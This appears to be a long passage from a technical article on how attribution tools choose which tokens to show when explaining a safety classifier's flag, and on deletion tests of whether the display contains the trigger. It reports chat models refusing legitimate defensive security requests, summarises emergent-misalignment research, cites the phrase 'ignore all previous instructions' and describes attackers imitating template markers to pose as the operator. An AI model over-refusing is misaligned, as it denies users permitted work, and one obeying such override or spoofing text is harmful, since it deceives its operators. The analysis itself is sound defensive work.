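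A tool can also set its threshold from many texts. *ADAG* (2026) gives an LLM a set of examples with the high-scoring tokens highlighted, and the LLM writes a description of them. The paper compares two thresholds: the k-th highest score in the whole dataset, and the highest percentile that still highlights at least k different strings. The percentile rule with k = 1 produced the best descriptions. Requiring at least one highlight is a sensible safeguard against a blank display. But the result is weak evidence of how few words are enough to explain a single flag, because an LLM that sees several examples may be able to work out a phrase from its pieces, while a reviewer usually has only one message.

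### Keeping a fixed share of the mass

The share-of-mass rule is the only one of the seven that limits how much of M the display leaves out. With an 80% threshold, the omitted words hold at most 20%. In the example, the threshold is 2.76 (80% of 3.45). "Poison" and five phrase words total only 2.75, so the rule adds a sixth phrase word. The one left out could be an unimportant word such as "her" or an important one such as "account". With a 90% threshold, the rule keeps all eight words.

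The number of words kept has no limit and depends on how concentrated the scores are. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) measured concentration for a different purpose, to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of flawed answers makes it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. For each token in 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice, it calculated how much the training had raised the model's log-probability of producing that token. In a Llama model, the top 1% of tokens held 9.6% of the positive mass, the top 5% held 32.4% and the top 10% held 50.5%. In a Qwen model, the top 5% held 31.2%.

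These tokens come from fine-tuning responses rather than classifier inputs, the scores are not gradients with respect to the input, and the percentages pool all the responses. They still show what an 80% rule would require if a classifier's scores were distributed the same way. The tokens between the top 5% and the top 10% held 18.1% of the mass, or about 3.6% for each 1% of tokens. Lower-ranked tokens can't hold more than that, so going from the 50.5% held by the top 10% to 80% takes at least another 8% of the tokens. For a 2,000-token prompt, the display would include more than 360 tokens. The scores that Singh and Chaudhary measured were more concentrated, with 45% or 70% of the signal in the top 5%, so an operator has to measure the concentration on its own flags before choosing γ.

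Even when attribution is highly concentrated, the top tokens may not be the ones a person would expect. In the Llama model, medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens but only 0.44% of the mass within the top 1%, while words of assurance such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" were over-represented. The ranking did have some causal value. When Masud and Parvez kept a small Llama model from learning from the top 40% of tokens, it gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% after full training and 8.0% when they excluded a random 40%. They tested only the 40% cut, so the experiment doesn't show that excluding the top 5% or 10% would have been enough.

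### Keeping local peaks

Kamp and colleagues proposed dynamic k, a method in which the pattern of scores in a sentence determines k, the number of words kept. It keeps each word that scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the sentence's average. The idea is that several high scores in a row are one signal and need only one highlight, which leaves room to highlight signals elsewhere in the text.

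In the example, none of the seven phrase words scores higher than both neighbours, so the rule discards the entire phrase. Exact ties are rare, but small differences don't help much. If the seven scores alternated between 0.36 and 0.34, the rule would keep "get", "her", "without" and "knowing" but drop "account".

To test dynamic k, Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small encoder, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used e-SNLI, a dataset in which people had highlighted about four words per sentence pair to explain the right answer. They then applied six attribution methods, four based on gradients and two on removing words, and measured how much the methods agreed. The agreement between two methods that keep the sets of words A and B is (|A| + |B|) / (2|A ∪ B|), which is 0.5 when the sets share no words and 1 when they are identical.

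Agreement generally rose as k increased. Partition SHAP and LIME, the two removal methods, agreed most, and pairs that included IG or gradient times input agreed least. Dynamic k averaged 7.3 words for IG and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. It improved agreement for IG and gradient times input, but only compared with small fixed values of k. For gradient times input, the gain was 0.10 over k = 1, 0.02 over k = 4 and nothing beyond k = 5. Agreement rises with the number of words anyway, so comparing about seven words with one favours dynamic k.

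A later paper by the same researchers makes the result look even weaker. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared each method with a copy of itself with randomly shuffled scores. Under the original rule, IG agreed slightly more with its shuffled copy (0.60) than with the real methods (0.58 to 0.59). Negative scores contributed to the problem by lowering the average, which let weak peaks through. Averaging only the positive scores reduced IG's k from 7.3 to 3.5, and all six methods then passed the test. This fix would make matters worse in the example, because the positive scores average 0.43 and no phrase word could pass, whatever its neighbours scored.

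Both papers measure agreement between attribution methods, which can agree on the wrong words. Neither involves a safety classifier or an LLM that generates text. They provide better evidence that comparisons of attribution methods depend on how the tokens to keep are chosen than they do for using peaks to explain flags.

### Scoring whole spans

In their 2024 paper, Kamp and colleagues also found that methods often choose different words within the same phrase. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", when the gradient norm picked the noun, gradient times input picked "the" about half the time. Roughly 10% of IG's top four tokens were punctuation marks, perhaps because the method had found the right area of the sentence but not the right word. When two methods were counted as agreeing if they chose any word in the same phrase, average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69. With random choices,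 it would have risen from 0.54 for words to 0.57 for phrases, so the larger units explain only part of the increase.

If scores are more reliable for an area of text than for a single word, it makes sense to sum them over each area before choosing which tokens to keep. In the example, the phrase's scores sum to 2.45, compared with 1.0 for "poison". Summing works because the evidence in a request is often spread over several ordinary words, none of which stands out by itself.

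The tool also needs a way to find the spans. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, tried every stretch of k consecutive words and kept the one with the highest total. In the example, this method would still select "poison" if k were two, because it scores 1.0 and two words from the phrase total only 0.70. If k were three, it would select three words from the phrase, which total 1.05. A parser can also find spans, but it can split the text too finely. The software that Kamp and colleagues used divided sentences of 24 tokens into about 15 pieces. It would probably split the request into pieces such as "get", "into" and "her account", and "her account" scores only 0.70. Clauses or sentences are safer units for flags.

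As with word pieces, summing scores favours long units and averaging favours short ones. A harmless sentence of 50 words at 0.05 each would total 2.5 and beat the phrase, whereas "poison" averages 1.0 and the phrase only 0.35. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over sentences. That would work here, because the second sentence averages 0.25 and the first 0.17, but it might not work with shorter units. A compromise is to subtract a small amount from each word's score before summing. With 0.1 subtracted, the phrase scores 1.75, "poison" 0.9 and the harmless sentence −2.5.

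Jain and colleagues compared keeping stretches of text with keeping separate words by training a new classifier on the kept text alone. Because the new classifier had no other input, the kept text is a faithful explanation of it, though not of the original classifier. Across all their scoring methods, separate words did slightly better, but with gradient scores the stretches did better on four of five datasets. People also found the stretches easier to read, rating them 3.88 out of 5 against 3.63 for separate words on film reviews, and 3.68 against 2.50 on reading-comprehension passages. A single stretch can show only one place in the text, so a tool for long inputs should keep several.

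### Letting the classifier set the length

A tool can choose k for each text by running the classifier on altered copies and seeing how many words it takes to change the result. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, masked the top word, then the top two and so on up to a limit, and chose the number of words whose masking changed the output most. With encoder models, this shortened the average selection from 20% of the text to 15% or 16% on three datasets, and from 10% to 7% on a fourth.

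Despite being shorter, the selections mostly scored higher on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the classifier's score falls when the kept words are removed. With IG scores and consecutive words, comprehensiveness improved by a factor of up to 1.4. This gain is partly expected, because the method chooses the length using nearly the same test. However, the classifiers usually preserved their predictions less well when they saw only the kept words. In the example, masking any positive word lowers the score, so the method would always keep as many words as the limit allows. With a limit of 20%, it would show "poison" and two words from the phrase.

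*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses the verdict to decide when to stop adding tokens. It presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard model built on an LLM that fills in masked text. The procedure ranks tokens by how much masking each one lowers the unsafe score, then masks them in order until a judge accepts the prompt or the allowance runs out, so the number of tokens depends on how much evidence there is. The ranking doesn't come from gradients, but a tool could apply the same stopping rule to gradient scores. In the example, it would stop after "poison" and three phrase words. The display would show enough words to change the verdict, though not necessarily the fewest or the most readable.

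### Negative scores and template tokens

Before applying any of these rules, many tools replace every negative score with zero, and they rarely report this as a cut. It is usually reasonable when explaining a flag, but if "lovely" scored −0.6 in the example, the display would hide that a friendly word had lowered the score. An engineer, or a user who wants to rephrase, might want to know that. If the tool used absolute values instead, the half-of-maximum rule would present "lovely" beside "poison" as a reason for the flag.

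The other cut removes template tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) excludes a list of "skip tokens" so that the scores fall on meaningful content. For Llama models, the list includes newlines and the markers that begin a text, enclose a speaker's label and end a turn. The main text also gives punctuation as an example of what is excluded, but according to an appendix, the main experiments kept it. Punctuation took up a tenth of IG's top four in the tests by Kamp and colleagues, so keeping or excluding it could change which words a reader sees.

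Admoni and colleagues identify template tokens by spelling or token ID, which is adequate for multiple-choice questions. In a flagged prompt, however, the user may have typed the same characters. An attacker can imitate the template's markers to make a message look like an instruction from the operator, and those markers may have helped trigger the flag. Excluding tokens by their position in the prompt removes only the real template, so any imitation stays visible.

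## How the discarded words can contain the trigger

A display of kept tokens can omit the trigger for three reasons. The attribution method may score the trigger so low that almost any cut would discard it, which requires another attribution method. The scores may be right but spread so thinly over a phrase that the selection rule drops it, which requires another selection rule. Or the classifier may have added up weak evidence from the whole text, in which case no short list explains the flag and the remedy is to say so.

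The uncut scores help to tell these faults apart. Suppose that deleting a phrase would prevent the flag, but the display doesn't show the phrase. If the phrase's uncut scores add up to a large number, the cut removed the trigger. If they add up to nearly zero, the scores were wrong. If the classifier still flags the text no matter which short set of words is deleted, no short explanation exists.

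In the calculations below, f is the logit difference, and the classifier flags a text when f is above 0. The variables a and b each equal 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent.

### Splitting

If a phrase's total score S is divided equally among m tokens, each token scores S/m. A rule that keeps only tokens scoring at least t therefore discards the whole phrase whenever S/m < t, even if S exceeds every other score in the text. The threshold t is half the maximum score if a tool keeps everything above that level, or the k-th highest score if it keeps the top k tokens.

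The half-of-maximum rule lost the request in the poison-garden message this way. If S = 3.0 is spread evenly across the tokens and t = 0.3, the display shows all of a ten-token request, because each token scores 0.30, but none of the same request written in eleven tokens, because each scores 0.27. Real scores are less even. At least one token always scores the phrase's average or more, so the display shows something as long as S/m is at least t, but that may only be a word like "the". Wordy users are therefore more likely to get an explanation that omits the trigger.

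Real classifiers react to phrases made of ordinary words. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, reports in its error analysis that openings such as "ignore all previous instructions" triggered a flag whether or not the request that followed was harmful. None of those four words is alarming by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one of them would learn very little.

### Redundancy

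Some texts contain two words that would each be enough for a flag. A simple model of this is

f = 4(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) − 2

With both words present, f is 2. Removing either one leaves f at 2, and removing both lowers it to −2. The gradient is 4(1 − b) with respect to a and 4(1 − a) with respect to b, so both gradients are zero when both words are present. Gradient norms, gradient times input, and masking one word at a time therefore all give both words a score of zero, although together they are the only cause of the flag.

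Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a form of redundancy inside LLMs. The attention mechanism outputs a weighted average of the positions' values, with weights that sum to 1. In their illustration, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing only the first position shifts its weight to the second and leaves the output at 1, and the output changes only if both are suppressed.

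They also derived how this affects gradients. Let s_j be the weight of position j, and g_j the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. Each weight comes from a raw attention score, and the gradient with respect to that score is s_j · Σ_k s_k(g_j − g_k). When all the positions with large weights contribute the same information, the differences g_j − g_k between them are near zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes. A token can also affect the output through its value, and the gradient through the value remains, so a duplicated word in a real guard model would probably get a reduced score rather than exactly zero.

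Edin and colleagues compare the problem to a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, the prisoner would still die if either one held fire, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither caused the death. Their method changes only the backward pass, flattening the attention weights before computing gradients. This approximates the effect of suppressing several positions together. Combined with two other corrections, it outperformed existing gradient methods in tests on LLMs that included hate speech detection.

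IG handles the two-word example better. Along the path from the baseline, both words are only partly present, and the gradient with respect to each falls steadily from 4 to 0. The average is 2, so each word scores 2. But with n interchangeable words, the same calculation gives each 4/n. If a user repeats a trigger word ten times, each copy scores 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 discards all ten because the redundancy has split the score among them. Adding up the scores of identical words before applying the threshold restores the total of 4.

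### Conjunction

A question about bleach or ammonia alone is usually harmless, but a question about mixing them may not be. If the classifier needs both words, the model becomes f = 4ab − 2, where a and b are 1 if "bleach" and "ammonia", respectively, are present and 0 if they are not. Then f is 2 when both words are present and −2 otherwise. A sparsified attribution that keeps only "bleach" shows the reader a word that could not have raised the flag alone.

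The table compares this classifier with the redundant one and with one that adds up the words' scores. The last two columns give the scores when both words are present.

| Classifier | f with both words | f with one word | f with neither | Gradient times input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough: 4(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) − 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| The words add up: 2a + 2b − 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
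| Both words are needed: 4ab − 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

IG gives identical scores for all three, so a reader can't tell from a score of 2 whether deleting that word would lower f by 0, 2 or 4. Gradient times input distinguishes them, but its scores sum to 0, 4 and 8, although the true change is 4 in every case. In a text that contained both a redundant pair and a conjunction, gradient times input would rank the conjunction first and could drop the redundant pair.

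*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a real-language example from film reviews: "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and to "fails", although the praise comes from the pair. SPEX runs the model on many masked versions of a text and fits a formula with terms for single words and combinations of words. On long inputs, this formula predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than single-word methods did. The three tasks tested did not include safety classification.

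The main drawback is that a text of 1,000 words would need roughly 38,000 runs of the model at the settings in the paper. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth as many. It relies on the finding that important combinations tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if three words matter together, pairs and single words among them usually matter too. This suggests that someone with limited computation could look for combinations among words that already have moderate scores. The words need not be close together, though, and in a long conversation they may come from different turns.

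### Cancellation

Because gradient times input sums over the embedding's dimensions, large effects can cancel within a single token. Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, −3). Its attribution score is 3 − 3 = 0, so the tool drops it. But replacing it with a word whose embedding is (0, 1) would lower a linear classifier's score by 3, enough to reverse many flags.

The attribution of zero correctly shows that blanking the token, by setting its embedding to (0, 0), would not change the score. IG with a baseline of zeros also gives zero. But a reviewer who wants to know whether another word would have avoided the flag needs that word as the baseline, and IG from (0, 1) gives the token an attribution of 3.

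A tool can look for such cases without trying every substitute by choosing tokens with a large gradient norm and a signed score near zero for replacement tests. The norm in this example is about 4.2, so the classifier is clearly sensitive to the token. The norm is a poor basis for the display because it has no sign.

### What a score can't establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this kind of ambiguity for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. IG and SHAP have both properties.

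The proof starts with a feature, such as one number in an embedding. For any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, and for any attribution score, there is a model that responds in that way and gives the feature that score. In the worst case, someone who sees only the score therefore can't tell two kinds of response apart any better than by guessing. In particular, a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. The result holds for any class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, so it applies to ordinary neural networks.

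The theorem covers the worst case, and a trained guard model may behave much better, so IG could still beat chance on a particular model. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test, but the tests used tabular data and images rather than text. The theorem also concerns changes near a feature's original value, whereas deleting a word moves its embedding a long way. For deletions, the table above shows IG giving the same scores whether or not removing one word would prevent the flag.

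Plain gradients are a partial exception to the theorem because they show whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. That helps little with text, where every edit is large. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Checking whether a flag remains without a particular phrase takes only one run, but finding the phrase is harder, because a text of 2,000 tokens contains about two million stretches of consecutive tokens and far more combinations of separate ones.

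Correlated words raise a further difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper works with tree ensembles and Lasso regression rather than text classifiers. But "bleach" and "ammonia" also tend to appear together, and retraining a classifier on similar data might well reverse their ranking.

### Flags that no short list explains

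When the evidence is spread evenly over many words, any short display leaves out nearly all of it, even if the scores are accurate. Suppose each of 200 words adds 0.02 to the logit and the bias is −2. The logit is then 2, so the classifier flags the text. A list of ten words holds 5% of the attribution mass, and deleting them lowers the logit only to 1.8. Preventing the flag would require deleting 100 words. Summing over sentences doesn't help much, since a 20-word sentence scores only 0.4.

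*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that may be of this kind. The paper studies streaming probes for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Even its improved probe did worse on long, harmless conversations between experts, where sustained technical discussion can produce activations that resemble those of malicious planning. A reviewer who saw three technical terms from such a conversation might blame those terms, although removing them would leave hundreds of others.

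A few words may also be enough to preserve a prediction without explaining it. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest gradient-times-input score for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. The models were for reading comprehension, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about images. The researchers removed words from the question or the second sentence and left the passage, first sentence or image intact.

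On average, between 1.5 and 2.3 words remained, and the models stayed about as confident as before. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people tried to answer the reduced reading-comprehension questions, their F1 score fell from 80.6 to 31.7.

A flag on the kept words alone is therefore weak evidence that they explain the original flag, because a meaningless fragment might trigger it too. In another of their findings, removing one other word from a question about a company that won a free advertisement changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. So scores computed on the full text don't show how the discarded words would affect the classifier without the kept ones.

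But Feng and colleagues did not show that low-scoring words usually contain the cause of a prediction. Removing those words left the predictions unchanged, so in that sense the low scores were often right. In one example, the question was where the Broncos, a football team, had practised, and the passage also mentioned a rival team. "Broncos" had the lowest score, and the model gave the same answer without it. A display without "Broncos" would look wrong to any reader, but it would correctly show that the model had not used the word.

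The models in that study are also much older than today's guard models. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data. After they trained the reading-comprehension model to be unsure about reduced questions, it needed 5.0 words on average instead of 2.3, with no loss of accuracy. Whether a modern guard would flag similar fragments would need to be tested on that guard.

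### When keywords are enough

If a classifier relies on single keywords, a short list can be entirely faithful. Suppose "bomb" adds 4 to the logit, the bias is −2, and the other hundred words have no effect but get scores between −0.05 and 0.05 because of approximation errors. Showing only "bomb" then gives the reader the whole trigger and discards only noise.

The way a probe combines its tokens' logits affects how likely this is. Some probes use a softmax average, which gives the highest logits most of the weight. If one token has a logit of 6 and 99 others have a logit of −2, the top token gets about 97% of the weight and the result is 5.7, a confident flag. An ordinary average would give −1.9, and the probe wouldn't flag the text. He et al. argue that this kind of weighting, in the probe or in its training, makes streaming probes react to isolated terms. Even then, the activations at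 the top token also reflect the words before it, so one token with a high logit doesn't guarantee that the trigger is a single word.

To test for keyword reliance, He and colleagues placed about 64 biological terms associated with weapons in 12 harmless contexts, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and translations. One LLM wrote the prompts, another rated how suspicious they looked, and only the 448 with the lowest possible rating were kept. Every probe was worse at separating harmful from harmless texts with this set than with the ordinary biology test sets, and the performance of a fine-tuned LLM classifier fell by a comparable amount. This suggests that larger classifiers use keywords too, but the experiment didn't include rerunning the classifiers with the terms removed, so the results don't establish how many of the errors the terms caused.

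The earlier probe emphasised the highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, whereas the new one averages the eight highest windows equally. On biology texts with a Llama model, this change in training alone raised a measure of accuracy at low false-positive rates from 65.4% to 78.8%. This is further evidence that a few high-scoring places may have been causing many of the errors. Because the windows overlap, a single extreme token can still raise all eight, so the new probe may also sometimes rely on single words.

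Wang, Wei and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in *False Sense of Security* (2025). Their probes separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions with over 98% accuracy on unseen prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier that only counted words and short word sequences scored 84% to 100%, so surface features were nearly enough for the task. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

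Wang and colleagues take the XSTest result as evidence that the probes rely on trigger words. But they also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while preserving the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless texts. GPT-4o then changed the phrasing as well on two of the datasets, and the share flagged there fell to between 0% and 17%. Phrasing could therefore explain many of the XSTest flags too, since those prompts also read like instructions or questions.

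Replacing "bomb" didn't prevent the flag for most of the altered prompts, so the word was not the only trigger. The phrasing may have been the trigger, or the word and the phrasing may each have been enough. A display that highlighted only "bomb" would be misleading, but almost any reviewer would accept it. The frequency adjustment in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* would make such a display more likely because it lowers the scores of words such as "how", "to" and "make". Yang and colleagues found such instruction words important even in an ordinary chat model, where the top instruction or formatting token scored about twice as high as the top harmful one.

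Evidence from refusals supports the same conclusion, though a chat model's refusal is not a classifier's flag. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to three chat models while defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 30.5% of the requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. A summary on Scale AI's blog, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data.

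The paper's own results give reason to doubt this. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the listed attack terms and statements that the user had authorisation together scored only 0.572 at predicting refusals, while embeddings of the whole prompt scored 0.827. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that about 5% of the requests contained a listed term. Those requests then account for about 13% of the refusals, and the listed terms can't explain the other 87%. The comparison also uses different requests rather than matched pairs, so part of the gap may come from what the students were asking for.

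One experiment in the study did change the wording. Requests with statements such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defenders, were refused 21.8% of the time. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote them without those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. For some requests, the trigger was apparently a phrase the user had added as reassurance. A reviewer would be unlikely to guess this, and a cut that kept only "exploit" would hide it.

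Developers are also trying to stop classifiers from relying on keywords. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* attributes some false positives to words such as "charge" and "punish" in harmless contexts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained partly on 155,769 harmless texts written as counterparts to harmful ones. A sensitive term such as "chlorine gas" appears in both kinds of text, so the classifier has to use it in combination with other words. If the training works as intended, these combinations and longer phrases replace single keywords, and they are harder to show in a few tokens. A display that was faithful for one version of a classifier may therefore start to omit triggers after retraining, even if the explanation tool stays the same.

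## Testing one explanation by deleting words

Anyone who can run the classifier can check whether a display contains the trigger, even without access to the classifier's gradients. For a single flag, the procedure has five steps:

1. Score the full text under the same policy, mode and threshold that produced the flag.
2. Delete the kept tokens and score the remainder.
3. Delete the remainder and score the kept tokens alone.
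4. Delete the same number of tokens at random and score the result, using 100 different random choices.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at several cut sizes, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

With four cut sizes, the test takes 409 runs of the classifier, nearly all of them for the random deletions. It deletes words only from the user's text and leaves the policy text and chat template unchanged.

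### Three measures from the same runs

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, defined two measures that these runs supply. If p is the classifier's score, then:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(remainder)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(kept tokens alone)

DeYoung and colleagues intended comprehensiveness to show whether an explanation includes all the words the prediction depended on, so a larger fall is better. Sufficiency shows whether the kept words are enough on their own, so a smaller fall is better. At a sufficiency of zero, the kept words alone score as high as the full text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares explanation methods by averaging each measure over cuts of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

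The remainder test needs no extra runs. It compares p(remainder) with the decision threshold instead of with the original score. The two comparisons can give different results, because a score can fall a lot and still stay above the threshold.

In the message about the aunt's poison garden, "poison" adds 1.0 to the logit and each of the seven words in the request for her account adds 0.35. The full text scores 0.875, and the threshold is 0.5. The table gives the results for displays of increasing length. The last column is the average fall over every deletion of the same number of words.

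| Kept words | Remainder | Kept words alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Fall after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "poison" | 0.721 | 0.378 | 0.154 | 0.498 | 0.029 |
| "poison" and one phrase word | 0.646 | 0.463 | 0.230 | 0.413 | 0.061 |
| "poison" and three phrase words | 0.475 | 0.634 | 0.400 | 0.241 | 0.137 |
| "poison" and six phrase words | 0.240 | 0.832 | 0.635 | 0.043 | 0.274 |
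| "poison" and the whole phrase | 0.182 | 0.875 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.323 |

The display that keeps only "poison" fails, although every attribution is exact. Without that word, the message still scores 0.721 and is flagged. The word alone scores 0.378 and isn't flagged. The rule that keeps 80% of the attribution mass shows "poison" and six phrase words. This display passes because those seven words score 0.832 alone and the rest of the message scores 0.240.

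Deleting "poison" lowers the score by 0.154, more than deleting any other single word, while random deletion lowers it by 0.029. Beating random deletion therefore shows that a word mattered to the score, but not that the display contains the trigger.

The random deletions are more useful for judging long displays, because deleting enough words will prevent almost any flag. In this message, deleting seven random words prevents the flag 28% of the time, and deleting eight prevents it 41% of the time. If deleting the displayed words prevents the flag, that is good evidence for the display only if deleting the same number of random words usually doesn't.

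Averages over cut sizes hide this kind of failure. For 16 words, cuts of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% keep one, two, four and eight words, and the averages are 0.37 for comprehensiveness and 0.29 for sufficiency. Neither average shows that the classifier still flags the remaining text after the one or two displayed words are deleted. Because a reviewer sees a display of only one size, the result for that size is the one that matters.

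Comprehensiveness also depends on how high the score was before deletion. If deleting the kept words lowers the logit from 7 to 4, the score falls from 0.999 to 0.982, a comprehensiveness of only 0.017. If deleting them lowers the logit from 2 to −1, comprehensiveness is 0.61. The fall in the logit, which is 3 in both cases, is worth recording as well.

### What a flagged remainder proves

If the classifier still flags the text after all the kept words are deleted, the discarded words are enough to cause a flag, so the kept words together are not the trigger of the original flag.

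A flag on the remaining words doesn't prove that the discarded words alone caused the original flag. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb and, in the next sentence, how to poison a colleague. If a tool keeps only the first request, the classifier still flags the rest, although it may have responded to both requests in the original message. Scoring the kept words separately helps. If the classifier flags them too, either request was enough, and the display is incomplete rather than wrong. In the garden message, the kept word "poison" wasn't enough but the remaining words were, which is a much more serious fault in the display.

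Sometimes the classifier flags neither the displayed words alone nor the rest of the text without them. For example, it may flag a text only when both "bleach" and "ammonia" appear, while the display shows only "bleach". Deleting "bleach" prevents the flag, so the display does contain a trigger, but it is incomplete.

Deleting words can also create a reason for a flag that the full text did not contain. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags "How do I kill the process my neighbour started?", and a tool that ranks words by gradient norm keeps "process" in its explanation. Deleting "process" removes the word that made the question harmless. The classifier may then flag the remaining text as a threat to the neighbour, whatever caused the original flag.

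If the classifier still flags the text that remains after the deletion, running the explanation tool again on that text can help find the missing trigger. In the garden message, a second run without "poison" shows all seven words of the phrase when the half-of-maximum rule is applied. A second run also helps when two words are redundant, because deleting one restores the gradient of the other.

The test in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) is built around recomputing the scores. It masks, for example, the top 10% of tokens, computes new scores for the masked text, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. Without the recomputation, redundant words would distort the result.

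### The objection that deletion makes unnatural text

Deleting words can leave a fragment like "poison get into her account without", and a classifier trained on whole messages may react to it unpredictably. Hase and colleagues credit Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete version of this objection, which is that when a model does worse on text with words removed, the cause could be either the lost information or the unfamiliar kind of input.

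Hase and colleagues don't accept this argument for a single trained model. They argue that the model's score changed because the words changed, and that a model used to such input would be a different model. But they worry that scores on unfamiliar input depend partly on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. They imagine an encoder trained to label single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token gives the same output for every word. The training data contained no mask tokens, so that output is largely arbitrary, yet every explanation of the model would depend on it.

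The objection is only partly right for the remainder test. If the classifier flags the remainder, it would also flag a user's message made up of those words. But it's unclear what this shows about the original message. The classifier might flag a garbled remainder because the text resembles an attempt to disguise a request, or fail to flag it because it can't interpret the text.

Two controls can reduce this doubt. The first is to delete random sets of words of the same size, which garbles the text to a similar degree. If these deletions rarely prevent the flag but deleting the kept words does, garbling is an unlikely explanation. The second control is for cases where the remaining text is still flagged. Researchers can delete random words from a hundred harmless messages and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags two, garbling alone seldom causes a flag, but if it flags forty,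 the remainder test provides little information about that classifier.

### Deleting, masking, rewording and retraining

The way a test removes words also affects how strange the text becomes. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens using five methods. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

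Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them were the two methods that worked best. Deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. On the same dataset, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did. Most guard models have no mask token, but their operators can block attention to chosen tokens. An outside auditor can only delete or replace words.

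Neutral rewording produces a normal text without gaps. If the message is changed to "My aunt's rose garden is lovely. How do I get into her account without her knowing?" and "rose" adds nothing to the logit, the score is 0.721, as with deletion. Keeping "poison" but changing the request to "How do I water her tomatoes while she is away?" gives a score of 0.378 if the new words add nothing. A reviewer can easily understand both versions and see directly whether different wording would have prevented the flag.

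The weakness of rewording is that the new words can have effects of their own. It is safer to try several replacements than to rely on one. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take this to its limit by replacing a prompt token with every token in the model's vocabulary. They weight each replacement v by how likely the model considers it in that place:

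A = log P(response | prompt) − log Σ_v P(v | rest of prompt) · P(response | prompt with v)

For a guard model, the response would be the verdict "unsafe". A large A means the verdict is much more likely with the actual token than with a typical alternative. Computing the sum for one prompt token takes a run for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most likely replacements, and twenty or so would be practical for a test of a few highlighted words.

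Hase and colleagues tested a related method, in which another model filled the gaps and they averaged over its guesses. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. But they were filling up to 80% of a text at once, and a model with so little context can easily invent content that changes the right answer. Replacing one word in an otherwise complete message is easier.

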